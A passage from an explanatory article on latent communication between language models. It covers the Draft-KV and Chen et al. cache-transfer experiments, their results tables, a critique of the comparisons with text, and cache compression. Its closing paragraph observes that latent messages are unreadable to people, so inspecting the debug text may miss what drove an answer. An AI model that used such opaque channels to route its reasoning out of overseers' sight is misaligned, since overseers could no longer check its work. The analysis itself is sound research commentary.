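For most pairs of models, the matrices and gates contain about a million trainable numbers, and both models stay fixed. In the first stage of training, the receiver has to reproduce a text from the sender's states alone. In the second, it answers general requests with the help of the sender's draft states. In the third, it answers science questions, and training penalizes the interface if a message from a different question makes the correct answer much less likely than it would be with no message.

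The penalty is there because a high pairing gain can be misleading:

pairing gain = system gain + (accuracy with no message − accuracy with another question's message)

A system can raise its pairing gain just by making wrong messages more harmful. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, the pairing gain on ARC-Challenge rose from 45.9 to 47.0 points, even though accuracy with the correct message fell by 0.6 points.

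To test whether the choice of states mattered, they trained a version that sent the states for the question instead of those for the draft. With a 1.7-billion-parameter sender and a 0.5-billion-parameter receiver, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 83.5% to 49.8%, and the pairing gain fell to 0.17 points. The sender's message was valuable because it carried the sender's work on the answer.

Draft-KV was tested on seven pairs of models. In the first kind of test, both models saw the same question. In the second, the evidence for each question was split randomly between the two models. These questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and require facts from several articles. For comparison, the receiver got the same draft as text instead. The table gives some of the results for Qwen models.

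| Sender and receiver | Test | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Draft as text | Draft-KV | Draft-KV, another question's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 0.5B | MMLU-Redux | 37.5% | 75.0% | 72.1% | 78.0% | 36.4% |
| 8B to 4B | MMLU-Redux | 71.6% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
| 0.6B to 0.5B | HotpotQA (split evidence) | 32.3% | 11.9% | 13.2% | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| 8B to 0.5B | HotpotQA (split evidence) | 32.3% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 15.1% |
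| 8B to 4B | HotpotQA (split evidence) | 42.7% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 45.1% | 37.9% |

With shared questions, the system gain averaged 24.2 points and the pairing gain 25.7, so the receiver clearly used the messages. Draft-KV beat text in 33 of 35 comparisons, by 5.85 points on average. With split evidence, it beat text in all 14 comparisons, by 6.41 points on average.

Draft-KV doesn't save time, because the sender still has to write the draft. With the 8-billion-parameter sender, a question from MMLU-Redux took 12.0 seconds using Draft-KV and 11.9 using text. Draft-KV also needed nearly twice as much arithmetic as text, because the sender processes the question and draft a second time.

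### Did the text lose anything?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the sender's states preserve information that the text doesn't fully retain. But Draft-KV produces these states by running the sender over the question and the finished draft, and the text reader has both. Anyone with the sender's weights could compute the same states from that text. The small receiver has different weights, so the states may still give it the benefit of the sender's better reading. In that case, the text would contain the information, but the receiver would be using it poorly.

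In one published example, the question is how many diagonals a regular octagon has. The draft correctly calculates the answer as 8 × 5 / 2 = 20. The receiver still answered 8 after reading the draft as text, but answered 20 with Draft-KV.

Many of the text reader's errors were on questions that the draft had answered correctly. With the 1.7-billion-parameter sender, the draft gave the correct answer to 3,462 MMLU-Redux questions. The receiver got about 311 of these wrong after reading the draft as text, compared with 96 when using Draft-KV. That difference of 215 questions makes up nearly four fifths of Draft-KV's total lead of 275. On ARC-Challenge, the same kind of error explains about two thirds of the lead.

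The remaining lead comes from questions that the draft got wrong. On these questions, the sender's states may have contained something that its stated answer did not, such as a strong second choice. But the correct answers may instead have come from the receiver's own knowledge. Wu and colleagues print seven examples in which Draft-KV corrected the sender, and in five of them the receiver was right without any message.

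Training is the most obvious difference between the two channels. Draft-KV's interface went through 25,000 training updates, which taught the receiver to use this sender's states and to give correct answers. The text reader had no such training. The pairing gain shows that Draft-KV's messages matter, but the comparison with text is still unfair.

The receiver's size also matters. Five of the seven receivers had 0.5 billion parameters and one had 0.6 billion, and models this small may be unusually bad at using written advice. With the seventh, which had 4 billion, Draft-KV led text by an average of 2.1 points with shared questions and 2.2 with split evidence, about a third of its overall average leads.

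The results with split evidence depend even more on how the receiver handles bad messages. Averaged over the 14 comparisons, the receiver scored 29.8% with no message, 25.9% with text and 32.3% with Draft-KV. So about 60% of Draft-KV's lead over text comes from text lowering the receiver's score. The receiver scored higher with no message than with text in nine of the comparisons, and higher with no message than with Draft-KV in six.

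This harm probably arose because the sender had only half the evidence but was told to reason briefly and give an answer. Many of its drafts must therefore have ended in a wrong guess. A more useful written message would have passed on the evidence itself, as the agents in Chu and Shen's product specification task did. The scoring also accepted only exact answers and would have rejected a correct fact in a full sentence, which may have favoured the trained interface.

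Chen and colleagues ran a test in which the text included all the evidence. Two senders each read one of the documents needed for a HotpotQA question, along with some irrelevant ones, before any agent was given the question. A third agent, the receiver, then answered it. With 8-billion-parameter senders and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, the receiver answered 56.0% of questions correctly using the senders' converted caches and 23.8% using their complete documents as text.

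The caches couldn't have contained more about those documents than the documents themselves. The receiver also scored only 35.9% when it got every document directly, without labels saying which agent had sent it. The text in these two conditions was nearly the same, so the 12-point gap shows how sensitive an untrained reader is to presentation. The adapter, by contrast, had been trained for this task. Developers who can train an adapter would benefit from it, but its higher score doesn't measure the information lost by using text.

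Wenzel's comparison also gives no sign of such a loss, since the latent channel matched text but never beat it. A fairer test would train the receiver on the same questions with the drafts as text. If that receiver still did worse than one using the latent channel, and the same was true of larger receivers, the case that text is the bottleneck would be much stronger.

### How much of a cache the receiver needs

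Removing parts of a latent message is another way to study what it contributes. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B send its cache for a question to a copy of itself. They divided the cache into 288 groups of keys and values across the model's layers. To rank the groups, they repeatedly switched off random attention heads and estimated how much each one affected accuracy. They kept the groups that seemed most important and set the rest to zero.

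When the receiver could also read the question, it did nearly as well with ten groups as with all 288. It scored 88.3% versus 91.7% on GSM8K, and 87.3% versus 88.0% on ARC-Challenge. When it couldn't read the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

The receiver could solve most of the problems from the question itself, and ten randomly chosen groups did about as well as the ten best, so the first result doesn't mean that ten groups contain nearly everything useful in the cache. The choice mattered more with 50 groups, where the selected groups gave 87.6% on GSM8K and random ones only 60.5%. An incomplete cache can therefore also mislead the receiver.

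How far a latent message can be compressed therefore depends on what the receiver already knows, as with a written note. A receiver that has the question may not need the space that *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found effectively unused, but discarding the same share of a cache would be risky when the receiver has no other source.

### The practical price

Text works between any two language models, whereas the trained channels need access to both models' internal states and a new translator for each pair and direction, so five different models would need up to 20 translators. A full cache for Qwen3-4B takes about 147 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, so a 1,000-token message would take 147 megabytes instead of a few kilobytes. People also can't read the messages, which removes one of the main attractions of Drexler's services. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts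 latent steps into readable text, and Draft-KV leaves a written draft. But in both systems the next model works from the vectors, so a person who checks the text may miss whatever influenced the answer.
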